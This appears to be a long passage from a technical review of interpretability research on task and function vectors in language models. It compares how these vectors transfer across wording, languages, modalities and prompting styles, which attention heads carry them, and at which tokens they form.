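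The vectors also worked about equally well across languages. On English sentences, Qwen3-8B scored 36.4 out of 100 without a vector, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels. It scored 53.7 with the English vector, 51.5 with the Chinese one and 54.4 with the Spanish one. On German sentences, the English vector did slightly better than the German one, 44.1 against 41.9.

The cosines should be compared with those for another task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine of 0.90 even though most pairs involved different relations, so the cosine of 0.94 could mostly reflect the shared English template and labels.

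In the harder version of the test, Xue and colleagues removed the instruction and listed colours and countries beside the emotions. Adding a vector raised the score on English sentences from 0.6 to between 45 and 50. This result has a similar weakness, because without a vector the model gave answers such as "yellow", and much of the improvement may come simply from answering with an emotion word, right or wrong. The study is good evidence that the vector doesn't depend much on the language of the input, but weaker evidence that it carries a shared method of detecting emotions.

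### Vectors shared between text and images

Task vectors can also carry over from text to images, a much larger change of input than a change of language. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, studied models that take both text and images. They extracted a hidden-state task vector from five text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and injected it while the model processed an image, such as a country's flag, with no examples in the prompt. They tested six tasks, including capitals, currencies and the colours of foods.

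These are the average accuracies on image queries in Idefics2, the best of their three models:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image query alone | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% |
| Vector from text examples | 51% |
| Image examples in the prompt | 43% |
| Vector from image examples | 31% |

Injecting the vector from text examples worked better than putting the examples in the prompt. When the examples were in the prompt, the model often described the image or repeated its input instead of doing the task. The text had produced a usable vector, since injecting it worked, but the model failed to apply it to the image by itself. A prompt can therefore trigger a task vector even when the model doesn't answer correctly.

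In a t-SNE plot, the vectors also clustered by task, although the two food tasks were hard to separate. Text and image vectors were mixed together. Luo and colleagues obtained working vectors from written instructions too.

They then took vectors from the text-only models underlying two of the image models. The cosine between matching vectors in the text-only and image models was 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with an average of 0.58 for mismatched pairs. The mismatched baseline makes these cosines much easier to interpret than the ones for emotions. Injecting the text-only model's vectors into the image model worked slightly better than injecting the image model's own.

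No one has run the same test on function vectors made from selected heads. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* extracts them from prompts with images and injects them into other prompts with images, so it can't show whether vectors from text prompts would work in image prompts.

### Why rewording seems to matter so much less

Across the 4,032 pairs Nadaf tested, vectors lost only a few percentage points on average when the wording changed. This seems to contradict the finding of near-perpendicular function vectors, but the two studies differ in what they changed in the prompt, how they extracted the vectors and where they injected them.

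The best-supported explanation is that a vector's stability depends on the kind of change made. The "salty" test inserted function vectors from three formats, all taken from the same heads, into the same prompt. One promoted English words, one French words and one a bracket, a difference that only the source format can explain. The other studies fit this pattern: the vector mostly carries over when the wording, input language or even modality changes but the answer keeps its form, while the function vector changes when the answer becomes a French word or a letter. In Nadaf's study, a change of template never changes the expected answer.

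The extraction method probably matters as well. Nadaf's subtraction removes any part of the format shared by prompts with and without demonstrations, whereas summing head outputs keeps it. The choice of heads also matters, since the concept vector from multiple-choice prompts promoted "sweet" where the function vector promoted a bracket.

But summing heads can't be the whole explanation, because Todd and colleagues also summed heads without subtracting anything, and their vectors still worked in 20 other templates. Those vectors lost more accuracy on zero-shot prompts than Nadaf's did, but the two studies also used different models and prompts.

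The size of the gains depends on the prompt that receives the vector. Nadaf's prompts already name the task, whereas the ambiguous prompts contain demonstrations of a competing task, which the vector has to overcome. Concept vectors, for example, work on ambiguous prompts but have almost no effect on zero-shot ones.

No study seems to have run both designs on the same models. The two studies share only Llama 3.1 8B, and for that model Nadaf's vectors come from the whole residual stream, while the similarities published in *Causality ≠ Invariance* come from one head. To separate the explanations, researchers could write a multiple-choice version of each of Nadaf's tasks, extract vectors by both methods, and inject every vector into every kind of prompt. If the format part of the vector interferes, subtracting the activations for multiple-choice prompts without demonstrations from the activations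 for those with demonstrations should give an antonym vector that promotes "sweet" instead of a bracket.

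## Demonstrations and instructions: which attention heads respond, and how strongly

A prompt can also specify a task with an instruction. "Map a country to its capital city", followed by "Egypt", should produce the same answer as three country-capital pairs followed by "Egypt", even though the prompts share only the query. If a model has one stable representation of the task, both prompts should lead to it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from both instructions and demonstrations.

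Both kinds of prompt end with the same "Q:" and "A:" lines and require the same answer. The answer format therefore doesn't change, unlike in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, where changing it separated the vectors.

### Extracting a vector from an instruction

The study covers 50 datasets, nearly all from Todd and colleagues, and 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its main results come from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

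The researchers showed example pairs to Llama 3.1 405B and had it write instructions for a much smaller model. Some instructions were short ("Map country names to their capitals") and others were several sentences long. For each task, the researchers kept the five instructions with the highest accuracy. They then averaged each head's output over 100 prompts, 20 for each instruction, using only prompts that the smaller model answered correctly.

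Scoring the heads is harder than with demonstrations. Patching needs a prompt that resembles the original but doesn't reveal the task, and Todd and colleagues got one by scrambling the outputs. Scrambling the words of an instruction would still leave "capital" in the prompt. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with one of three kinds of uninformative text instead:

| Kind of text | How they made it | A replacement for "Create an opposing term" |
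|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Drew each token so that it was about as probable as the matching token of the instruction | "Success bearings line example" |
| Real text | Took the opening of a Wikipedia passage with a similar length and probability | "The adult cattle egret" |
| Another task's instruction | Took one with a similar length and probability | "Provide the plural version" |

The choice of replacement text affects what the scores mean. A phrase about egrets contains no instruction, so a head could raise the probability of the right answer just by carrying a signal that there is a task to do. When the replacement is an instruction to make a plural, that signal is already present, and the head has to carry information about which task it is. Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over all three kinds of text and over short and long instructions, so their list may include both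 heads that signal a task and heads that identify it. The lists from the separate conditions were similar, though one kind of text gave a somewhat different list from the other two.

The rest follows the original recipe, with the top 20 heads and injection a third of the way through the model.

In the best models, this raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. With the instructions in the prompt, the four main models scored 71–85%, so the vector recovered much, but not all, of the benefit. Using a fixed layer is a stricter test than taking the best score from many settings, as the replications did. It was probably too strict for base Llama 3.1 8B, where the vector did little at layer 11 but the best layer was 15.

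### Which heads the two prompts share

The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions had seven heads in common in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the heads are therefore different, but the overlap is about ten times what chance would give, since two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average in either model.

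A cutoff at 20 heads can also exaggerate the difference. The demonstration heads' effects are concentrated in a few heads. In the four main models, the mean effect of the top 20 demonstration heads was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top 20 instruction heads, but the median was only 1.3 to 2.9 times as large. Many instruction heads have small effects of similar size, so small errors in the scores can change which of them make the list. Noise can't explain the whole difference, since the lists from short and long instructions agreed fairly well.

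The heads on both lists tend to be in later layers. Their outputs for demonstrations and for instructions also become more similar with depth, so the two kinds of prompt may start with different heads and converge later in the model.

### Swapping heads and outputs

A function vector depends on a set of heads and on the prompts used to average their outputs. Davidson and colleagues tried taking the heads found with instructions and averaging their outputs over demonstration prompts, and also tried the reverse. Both mixtures did worse than the ordinary vectors, which use the same kind of prompt for both steps. As a check, they also built vectors from other heads. Vectors from the heads with the smallest effects did nothing, and vectors from the heads with the most negative effects often lowered accuracy.

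Between the two mixtures, instruction heads with demonstration outputs usually did better than demonstration heads with instruction outputs. Davidson and colleagues see this as a sign that inferring a task from demonstrations is the more basic ability, and that instruction-following uses heads with a minor role in it. They support this with the heads' average effects on the probability of the correct answer, here in percentage points:

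| Heads found with | Effect measured on | Llama 3.2 3B | 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| Instructions | Demonstrations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Demonstrations | Instructions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

In every model the second row is higher than the third, so instruction heads help more with demonstrations than demonstration heads help with instructions. But the strongest heads also have much larger effects on demonstration prompts than on instruction prompts. The result reverses when we divide each effect by that of the strongest heads on the same prompts. Instruction heads reach only 16–25% of the demonstration heads' effect on demonstration prompts, while demonstration heads reach 28–50% of the instruction heads' effect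 on instruction prompts.

The asymmetry is weak evidence about which ability is more basic, because demonstration outputs may carry a stronger signal whichever heads they come from. The accuracy results don't rule this out, since each mixture changes the heads and the outputs together. Davidson and colleagues answer a similar objection by noting that the median head has a smaller effect on demonstration prompts than on instruction prompts, but the comparison here concerns the top heads.

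The researchers also added the two vectors to the model together. In three of the four main models, this gave higher accuracy than either vector alone, as expected if the vectors carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so at least some of the benefit comes from making a larger addition rather than from adding different information. Doubling one vector matched the pair less often when the researchers used each model's best layer or tested a vector on the kind of prompt it didn't come from.

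### Vectors borrowed from a post-trained model

Instruction vectors worked better in post-trained models than in base models. In the OLMo 2 family, which has a published version for each stage of training, they improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little.

Davidson and colleagues then injected the post-trained models' instruction vectors into the base models. This raised accuracy in three base models almost to the level of the post-trained ones, but had little effect in the Llama 3.2 models. The later layers of the three models that improved could therefore use a good instruction vector, and the problem was in producing or extracting one.

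Base OLMo 2 7B clearly picks up the task from an instruction. With its five best instructions, it scored 82%, almost the same as the 84% of the final post-trained version. But the 20 chosen heads capture less of the task, so a prompt that the model handles well can still produce a weak vector.

### Removing one ability and keeping the other

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, switched heads off instead of adding vectors. They gave every head in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. With the model's weights frozen, they trained the gates to minimise

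$$\mathcal{L}(G) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(G) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}}(G)$$

where each term measures how badly the gated model predicts the answers to one kind of prompt. Training therefore looks for gates that preserve performance with instructions while destroying it with demonstrations, or the reverse. They trained one set of gates on five of Todd's six main tasks and tested it on the sixth.

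The gates transferred to the sixth task. Gates trained to remove learning from demonstrations reduced accuracy with demonstrations to zero, so the heads involved can't be specific to one task. These gates largely preserved accuracy with instructions in three of the six tasks, while gates trained to remove learning from instructions largely preserved accuracy with demonstrations in four.

The plurals task shows how uneven the separation can be. Gates that removed instruction-following cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, and accuracy with demonstrations only from 98% to 92%. Gates that removed learning from demonstrations cut accuracy with demonstrations to 0%, but they also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. They removed most of the ability they were supposed to keep, though the paper describes this drop as modest.

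This result is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of prompt depend on partly different heads, and it doesn't depend on a cutoff at 20. Its weakness is that the gates were found by a search. Nam and colleagues trained ordinary gates ten times on two other datasets, of grammar and common-sense questions, and in most models fewer than 5% of heads helped in all ten runs. A model therefore seems to have several sets of heads that are each enough for a task. The gates show that the two abilities can be separated, but the intact model may still use many heads for both.

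### Heads whose output describes the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on antonyms can differ by a factor of four on the same set of words, depending on the wording of the instruction and the number of examples. Yang and colleagues looked for something inside the model that all these prompts share and that could explain the difference.

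They applied the logit lens to the output of single attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one head in layer 16 converts to "cities" and "towns" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries and capitals that ends in "Japan:". For prompts that ask which company makes a product, the same head converts to "companies" and "firms". These words describe the task or the kind of answer, not the answer itself. Yang and colleagues call such components lexical task heads and select them like this:

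1. Write a list of words for the task. For antonyms it includes "opposite", "reverse" and "opposing".
2. For each prompt, convert the head's output at the last token and take the ten highest-ranked tokens.
3. Count the prompt as a match if at least one of the ten is on the list.
4. Select the head for that task and that style of prompt if at least 10% of the prompts match.

One study examined 17 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and repeated parts of the work in other models, 13 in all. Using only prompts the model answered correctly, it found that on average 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations.

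To test whether the heads affect the answer, researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, scaled the averages, and put them back into the same heads while the model processed a zero-shot prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from demonstrations worked about as well as outputs from several instructions. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not work, even though related tasks use many of the same heads.

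That last control, which Nadaf's study of rewording lacked, indicates that the outputs carry information about which task to do, not only a general push towards answering.

The method also worked to some extent on longer problems. On two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the country where a park is, patching the heads for both steps recovered 12–50% of performance. Moderately strengthening the heads that convert to "Python" while the model was completing JavaScript code made it switch to Python 90% of the time, although in the published example it wrote the Python inside JavaScript comments. Strengthening the heads further made the model only repeat the word "Python".

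### How lenient the selection rule is

A head qualifies if at least one of its ten top tokens matches the list in at least 10% of the prompts. This threshold is low, but chance alone wouldn't be enough to meet it. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if a head's ten top tokens were random and the list had 20 words, only about 0.16% of prompts would match.

The rule is also lenient about differences in how often a head responds. A head that converts to "city" in 95 of 100 instruction prompts and 11 of 100 demonstration prompts would count as shared, even though it responds almost nine times as often to instructions. The 73% is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of prompt activate a head equally. The threshold can also hide similarity, because a head with 11 matches in one style and 9 in the other counts as not shared.

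A single match can also be weak evidence. For "What company makes the Game Boy Advance? It's", the first five tokens of one head were "Quiz", "company" and three fragments. The word "company" is in the prompt, so the head may only be copying it. Copying alone can't produce the overlap, because the demonstrations contain no such word and a head that only copies wouldn't qualify on them.

Yang and colleagues found comparable heads when they used word lists written by three other language models, so the results don't depend much on the researchers' own vocabulary. They also varied all three thresholds and found that stricter ones leave fewer heads, but this analysis doesn't give the overlap between prompting styles. Recomputing the 73% with, for example, three matching tokens in half of the prompts would show whether the strongest heads are shared too.

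They also point out that the shared heads produce the same words for both kinds of prompt. This is partly a result of how the heads were selected. A head counts as shared for a task only if its output matches the same short word list for both kinds of prompt, so the two outputs are bound to resemble each other somewhat. The patching results are better evidence, because the selection rule doesn't guarantee that the outputs will have the same effect on accuracy.

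Many of the words describe the type of answer, not the relation. "Cities" fits capitals, but it would also fit a country's largest city. The word lists for parks and landmarks are about countries, and the list for translation into French contains only words for "French". Some heads produce "capital" or "opposite", but a head that qualifies through "cities" may pass the type of answer to later layers while the rest of the prompt supplies the relation.

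### Why one study finds different heads and the other finds shared ones

The three studies select heads by different rules and count the overlap in different ways:

| Study | How a head qualifies | Set of heads | Shared by demonstrations and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Large average effect on the answer's probability | The top 20, the same for every task | 4 or 7 of 20 |
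| Nam and colleagues | Training the gates closes it | One set of gates for all tasks | Removing one ability spared the other in 3 or 4 of 6 tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Output converts to a word for the task | Every head above the threshold, chosen for each task | 73% on average |

An invented example shows how these results are compatible. Patching head A raises the probability of the right answer by 5 points with demonstrations but has no effect with instructions. Patching head B has no effect with demonstrations but raises the probability by 3 points with instructions. Patching head C raises it by half a point with either, and the head's output decodes to the word "city" in both cases. If we pick the head with the largest effect, we get A for demonstrations and B for instructions, so there is no overlap. If we pick heads by the words their outputs decode to, we get C both times, so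 the overlap is complete.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. Yang and colleagues compared their heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found little overlap. The "mostly different" and "mostly shared" results therefore describe largely different sets of heads.

The papers also count heads differently, which widens the gap. Davidson's list has a fixed length and averages over tasks, so it leaves out a head that matters only for capitals, which Yang's sets can include because each covers a single task and has no fixed length. A head that ranks 19th for demonstrations and 22nd for instructions would also make only the first of two top-20 lists, while a threshold could easily include it in both.

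The selected heads may also work at different stages. Some could work out the task from examples and others could read it from an instruction, before later heads put the result into a common form. Davidson and colleagues found more sharing and more similar outputs in later layers, which fits this account, and most of the lexical heads in Yang's examples are in the second half of the model. Researchers could test this, which neither study did, by switching off the demonstration heads and checking whether the later heads still convert to "cities" when the prompt contains examples, then doing the same for instructions.

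### Strength of activation and failed prompts

Averages over successful prompts are weak evidence about triggering, but Yang and colleagues also compared successful prompts with failed ones. The successful prompts activated more of the shared lexical heads, and those heads' output vectors were longer.

This is direct evidence that prompts trigger the heads to varying degrees. A failing prompt may activate the right heads too weakly to override what the model would otherwise do. For example, when asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gave the name of the film instead of Dodge. The representation can therefore be the same across prompts but still unreliable, because its strength varies.

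A longer vector can still carry no clearer a signal, though, because the length of a head's output reflects everything the head writes, not only the part that converts to "company". Failed prompts may also contain harder queries. If the model has little information about a country, that could cause both a weak head output and a wrong answer, even if the weak output doesn't cause the wrong answer.

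The number of demonstrations gives a second comparison. As Yang and colleagues added examples, more lexical task heads became active and their outputs grew longer. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their outputs. This may help explain why more examples improve accuracy. By itself, however, the correlation is weak evidence, because anything that grows with the number of examples would correlate with accuracy, including the model's familiarity with the answer format. (How the vector itself develops as examples accumulate is a separate question, which requires measurements along the prompt.)

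The intervention is more convincing. Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with their averages from successful prompts, and scaled those averages up. The model then answered some of these prompts correctly. Accuracy started at zero because only failed prompts were chosen, so any change had to be an improvement. But the earlier control with outputs from a related task makes it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have had the same effect.

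They also traced part of how these heads affect the answer. The outputs of other heads, which they call retrieval heads, convert to the answer, such as "Tokyo". When they strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads had outputs that converted to the right answer, and each added more to that answer's score. The lexical task heads therefore seem to help later heads select the relevant fact from everything the model associates with Japan.

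Only some of the failed prompts recovered, and for some tasks the heads account for as little as 10% of performance. Weak activation is therefore one of several causes of prompt sensitivity, as Yang and colleagues also say. They add that tasks without a simple name may work differently, because the method can find only heads whose outputs convert to recognisable words.

### Demonstrations that fit two tasks

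A prompt can also fail because its examples trigger the wrong task. Yang and colleagues noticed this in a prompt intended to make the model name the producer of each item. The examples paired Siri with Apple, and Hwasong-6, a North Korean missile, with North Korea. When the prompt then asked about the Bluesmobile, the model answered "America". The missile example fits "name the country" as well as "name the producer".

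With the same queries, prompts that contained this misleading pair activated fewer of the heads for producers, and activated them more weakly, than prompts that had only clear pairs, such as Gmail and Google. The heads for countries were more active with the misleading prompts.

A second test used lists of numbers. The clear examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, which show that the rule is to pick the even number. In the ambiguous version, the second example was [4, 3] → 4, so "pick the first number" also fits. The model picked the even number 94% of the time with the clear examples and 0% with the ambiguous ones.

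The drop to 0% is evidence that a small change in the examples can switch the model from one task to another, and not really a failure to infer a task. The model could not determine which of the two rules the researchers meant, and it apparently chose the first number every time.

The head measurements in this test are harder to interpret because the heads for the even-number task convert to "pair", "two", "duo" and "couple", which describe a list of two numbers at least as well as they describe evenness. The heads for the other task match it much more clearly, converting to "first" and "starting". The producer test is therefore better evidence that competing tasks weaken each other's signal.

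### Instruction vectors and effects that don't add up

Patching heads one at a time assumes that each has a measurable effect by itself. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that this assumption fails for the representation of an instruction. They studied the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models on eight tasks. These include two pairs of tasks that use the same queries with different instructions, such as giving the comparative or the antonym of an adjective.

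Davidson and colleagues read their vectors at the end of the prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues read what they call an instruction vector from the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, before the model has seen the query. To test it, they gave the model a filler token followed by the query, and overwrote the filler token's residual stream with the instruction vector at one, two or three layers.

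Overwriting at two layers often helped more than the two separate effects combined. In symbols, their claim is that

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \geq f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

where $f$ measures the improvement and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors from layers $i$ and $j$. They call this superadditivity. If they are right, patching components one at a time undervalues them, which might help explain why Davidson's instruction heads had such low individual scores.

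The size of the effect is uncertain. One of the two measures of improvement is the reciprocal rank of the correct token, which is 1 for first place, 0.1 for tenth and 0.01 for hundredth. Suppose the correct token starts at rank 1,000. If each vector alone brings it to rank 100, each produces a gain of 0.009. If both together bring it to rank 1, the gain is 0.999, more than fifty times the sum of the separate gains. This could happen even if the two vectors' effects on the token's raw score were additive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report the same pattern with the raw score, which is harder to attribute to the choice of measure.

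They also tested the inequality on individual samples, but the statistics look wrong. They marked each sample as 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't, then ran a t-test. The published values fit a test that compared the average mark with 50 instead of 0.5. For example, −4,999 appears several times in the tables, and such a test gives exactly that value when the inequality holds for one sample in 100. Under that test, every result would be highly significant, whatever the samples showed. For layers 3 and 7 on the question of whether an animal can fly, the value for the most heavily trained 1-billion-parameter model corresponds to the inequality holding for about half of the samples. The significance tests therefore don't support superadditivity, and the case for it rests on the average improvements.

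The researchers also wrote 200 versions of each instruction and trained a linear classifier to identify the task from the instruction vector. The classifier was right more than 98% of the time in both base and post-trained models. The vectors for different wordings of a task therefore have something in common, though it may be only a topic word such as "colour" or "fly". And as Li and colleagues showed for demonstrations, a classifier can identify the task even at tokens where patching has little effect.

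Bigoulaeva and colleagues used a method that doesn't require patching to trace which attention heads connect the instruction's last token to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. Heads in the earliest layers behaved almost identically across tasks, while those in later layers differed. They conclude that general-purpose heads build the vector and that the vector then determines which later components the model uses. Base models also formed such vectors, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that only post-training lets the vectors select the later components.

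The vector may form as soon as the instruction is complete enough to act on. In one instruction, the first sentence asked whether an animal can fly and the second asked for "yes" or "no". More of the traced connections to the answer started at the first full stop than at any other token examined, even though the answer format came only in the second sentence.

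## Where in the prompt the vector appears and how it changes with more examples

Most studies read the task vector at a single token, usually the last one before the answer. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested the other labels and punctuation marks in the prompt. They used the 4B, 12B and 27B base versions of Gemma 3 and repeated much of the work on the 4B, 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3.

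Their 14 simple tasks include antonyms, translation into French, picking the last of five words, and counting the colours in a list of three words. They chose the layer for each task using 50 queries and tested on the rest, usually more than 400, so the accuracies are not inflated by picking the layer that does best on the test words.

At each token, they ran both tests described earlier, training a linear classifier to identify the task from the activation and injecting that activation into a zero-shot prompt.

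### One prompt, token by token

One prompt contains eight antonym pairs, each written like "Q: true" on one line and "A: false" on the next. Every pair contains the same five formatting tokens. The table gives the results at the eighth pair in the largest Gemma 3 model, at layer 29, where vectors most often worked best. The last column shows the results of injection at the layer that worked best for each token.

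| Token | Read so far of this pair | Classifier accuracy | Effect when injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Q" | Nothing | 95.0% | Almost none in most tasks |
| Colon after "Q" | Nothing | 99.8% | Almost none in most tasks |
| Line break | The query | 99.4% | Almost none in most tasks |
| "A" | The query | 93.7% | Almost none in most tasks |
| Colon after "A" | The query | 99.4% | Restores the task in most cases |

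The classifier chose among 11 tasks, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. Its accuracy was at least 74% at every layer tested in all three Gemma models.

The usable vector therefore appears at the colon before an answer, is missing from the formatting tokens that follow, and reappears at the next such colon, rather than building up steadily along the prompt. In a few tasks, including naming the company that makes a product and picking the first of five words, other tokens also had some effect.

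Function vectors showed the same pattern in Qwen3, even though the researchers chose a new set of heads for every token they tested. They couldn't get function vectors to work on zero-shot prompts in Gemma 3. They suspect the vectors are too weak relative to Gemma's residual stream, which grows in the later layers, and need scaling up.

### Why a readable task may not be usable

The classifier may often succeed only by recognising vocabulary, since capitals prompts contain many country names and French prompts many French words. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and also tested tasks that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list and picking its first word.

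In another test, they trained classifiers on the four tokens that don't normally yield a usable vector and applied them to the colon before the answer. The classifiers identified every task correctly except those that operate on lists, where accuracy was 75% (guessing among those tasks would give about 6%). Some information about the task must therefore take a similar form at all these tokens. For list tasks, that information may reflect visible differences, such as the length of the list and the number of words in the answer, rather than the operation itself.

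The injection results have a different weakness. Li and colleagues put each activation into the matching token of the zero-shot prompt, so an activation from "A" went into "A". This works only if the colon that follows picks up the task from the "A" position in the later layers. In an ordinary prompt, the colon can attend to the demonstrations directly, so it may never need to get the task from "A". A failure at "A" could therefore mean that the activation lacks a usable vector, or that the model doesn't use a vector at that position.

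To distinguish between these explanations, they moved activations between kinds of token. Activations from the colon after "Q" had some effect when injected into the colon before the answer, though this depended on the task and model. Vectors from the colon before the answer also worked at several other positions in Qwen3. The usable information is therefore less confined to one token than the table suggests, though that token is still by far the best place to read it.

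A researcher who reads the wrong token could easily conclude that a prompt produces no task vector when the vector is one token later. This is a risk when the wording or answer format changes, because the token before the answer changes too. Reading one token too early may also explain why the multiple-choice function vectors in *Causality ≠ Invariance* promoted an opening bracket, since the vector for the answer itself may have formed at the next token.

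*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) calls the question of where to obtain task vectors "still somewhat controversial". A classifier can't settle it, since all five tokens would have passed that test. Failing to read something from an activation isn't conclusive either, because Nadaf found that vectors can steer a model to answers that the logit lens rarely reveals.

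### What the other tokens contribute

A token that fails the injection test can still be important to the prompt as a whole. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* by hiding parts of the demonstrations. They let the model process the whole prompt, then stopped it from attending to one type of token in the demonstrations while it worked on the test item.

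Researchers compared template tokens, such as "Article:" and "Answer:", with content tokens, the meaningful words of the example texts. On six classification datasets, hiding the content tokens lowered the average accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 70.7% to 66.9%, while hiding the template tokens lowered it to 37.9%. Mistral 7B lost 0.6 points when the content tokens were hidden and 22.8 points when the template tokens were hidden.

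The content words still mattered, but indirectly. The original Llama 7B scored 72.8% when Bai and colleagues hid these words and 54.9% when they deleted them from the prompt. Information from the content words must have reached the template tokens before the model got to the test item.

This fits Li's results if the colon before the final answer combines information from many earlier tokens, none of which is enough alone. Template tokens also matter more in some models than in others. In Gemma 3 4B, on three datasets, accuracy was 81.4% with the template tokens hidden and 85.6% with the content tokens hidden, a much smaller gap than in Llama 2.

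Bai and colleagues always left the answer labels visible, and Li and colleagues tested only formatting tokens, so neither study shows what the answers in the demonstrations contribute.

### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Kharlapenko and colleagues found a specific role for those answers in Gemma 1 2B, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

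$$x \approx b + \sum_k \theta_k d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_k$ is a direction called a feature, and most of the weights $\theta_k$ are zero. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the texts where its weight is highest.

Applied directly to a task vector, the autoencoder returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant. One reason is that a task vector averages many residual streams, whereas the autoencoder learned from individual ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights to minimise

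$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_k |\theta_k|$$

where the first term measures how badly the model predicts the answers to zero-shot prompts after injection of the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the use of many features. Across several models, this removed 50–80% of the active features and kept most of the vector's effect.

The researchers call some of the remaining features task-execution features. On ordinary text, these are active just before a word that completes the task. The one for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the model has seen "cold". They also found task-detection features by tracing which features affect the answer. These are active on the word that completes the task.

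Their prompts used an arrow between input and output. This is how each kind of feature's total activation was divided among the tokens, averaged over tasks:

| Token | Task-detection features | Task-execution features |
|---|---|---|
| Input word | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Arrow | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| Output word | 96.8% | 6.5% |
| Line break | 0.0% | 0.5% |

In "hot → cold, big →", the detection feature is therefore active mainly on "cold", and the execution feature mainly on the arrows. The selection method probably exaggerates this separation, because the researchers extracted execution features from vectors read at arrows and looked for detection features that worked when injected at output words. But the features follow a similar pattern in ordinary text, which has no arrows and which the researchers didn't use to select the features.

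To test whether the detection and execution features are connected, the researchers removed the detection features while keeping the attention patterns fixed. The matching execution features became much less active in most tasks. The connection was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for changing a verb into its "-ing" form, so the model may detect those tasks in another way.

Injecting a detection feature at the output word of a made-up pair also improved the model's predictions on the task, so an injected signal can evoke a task from positions other than the token before the answer. A signal injected at an output word still has to reach the next arrow through later layers, whereas an execution feature is already at the arrow.

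Most features of both kinds helped with one task or a few related ones. The translation tasks shared a general translation feature but also needed a separate feature for the language. This fits the evidence from Laiyk and colleagues that translation vectors are only partly specific to one target language.

### More examples usually give a better vector

Li and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples and injected them into zero-shot prompts. In Gemma 3, vectors from prompts with more examples restored more accuracy in 12 of the 14 simple tasks. (The first version of the paper counted 11, listing picking the middle of five words as another failure.) As examples were added, accuracy with the vector rose roughly in proportion to accuracy with the examples themselves.

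We would need scores for individual prompts, not just these averages, to tell whether every prompt produced a somewhat better vector or more prompts produced a good one.

Wang and colleagues examined how the examples in one prompt combine, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They blocked the last token's attention to everything except one example and the query, and extracted a function vector $v_i$ for that example. They then fitted

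$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with one weight for each position in the prompt, shared across a batch of prompts. The fitted vectors had a mean cosine of at least 0.925 with the real ones. A high cosine is unsurprising when every $v_i$ comes from the same task, but injecting the fitted vectors also recovered most of the real vectors' accuracy, which is stronger evidence that the examples add up.

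If each example contributes the task direction plus some random noise, averaging gives diminishing returns. Let the task direction $r$ have length 1 and let each example's noise have an average squared length of 1. The average of $n$ examples then has a noise variance of $1/n$, and two vectors from different prompts have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/n} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This value is 0.50 with one example, 0.80 with four, 0.89 with eight and 0.97 with 32. Most of the increase comes by the fourth example. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a possible, untested explanation, that later examples mostly repeat what the vector already contains.

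Real examples don't contribute equally. With ordinary demonstrations, the heads that build the function vector attend more to later ones. Wang and colleagues also wrote prompts in which about two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one task. In a past-tense task with ten examples, the three that fitted only one task received 61% of the attention that went to examples. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, this share fell to 32%, close to the 30% those three would get if attention were spread evenly.

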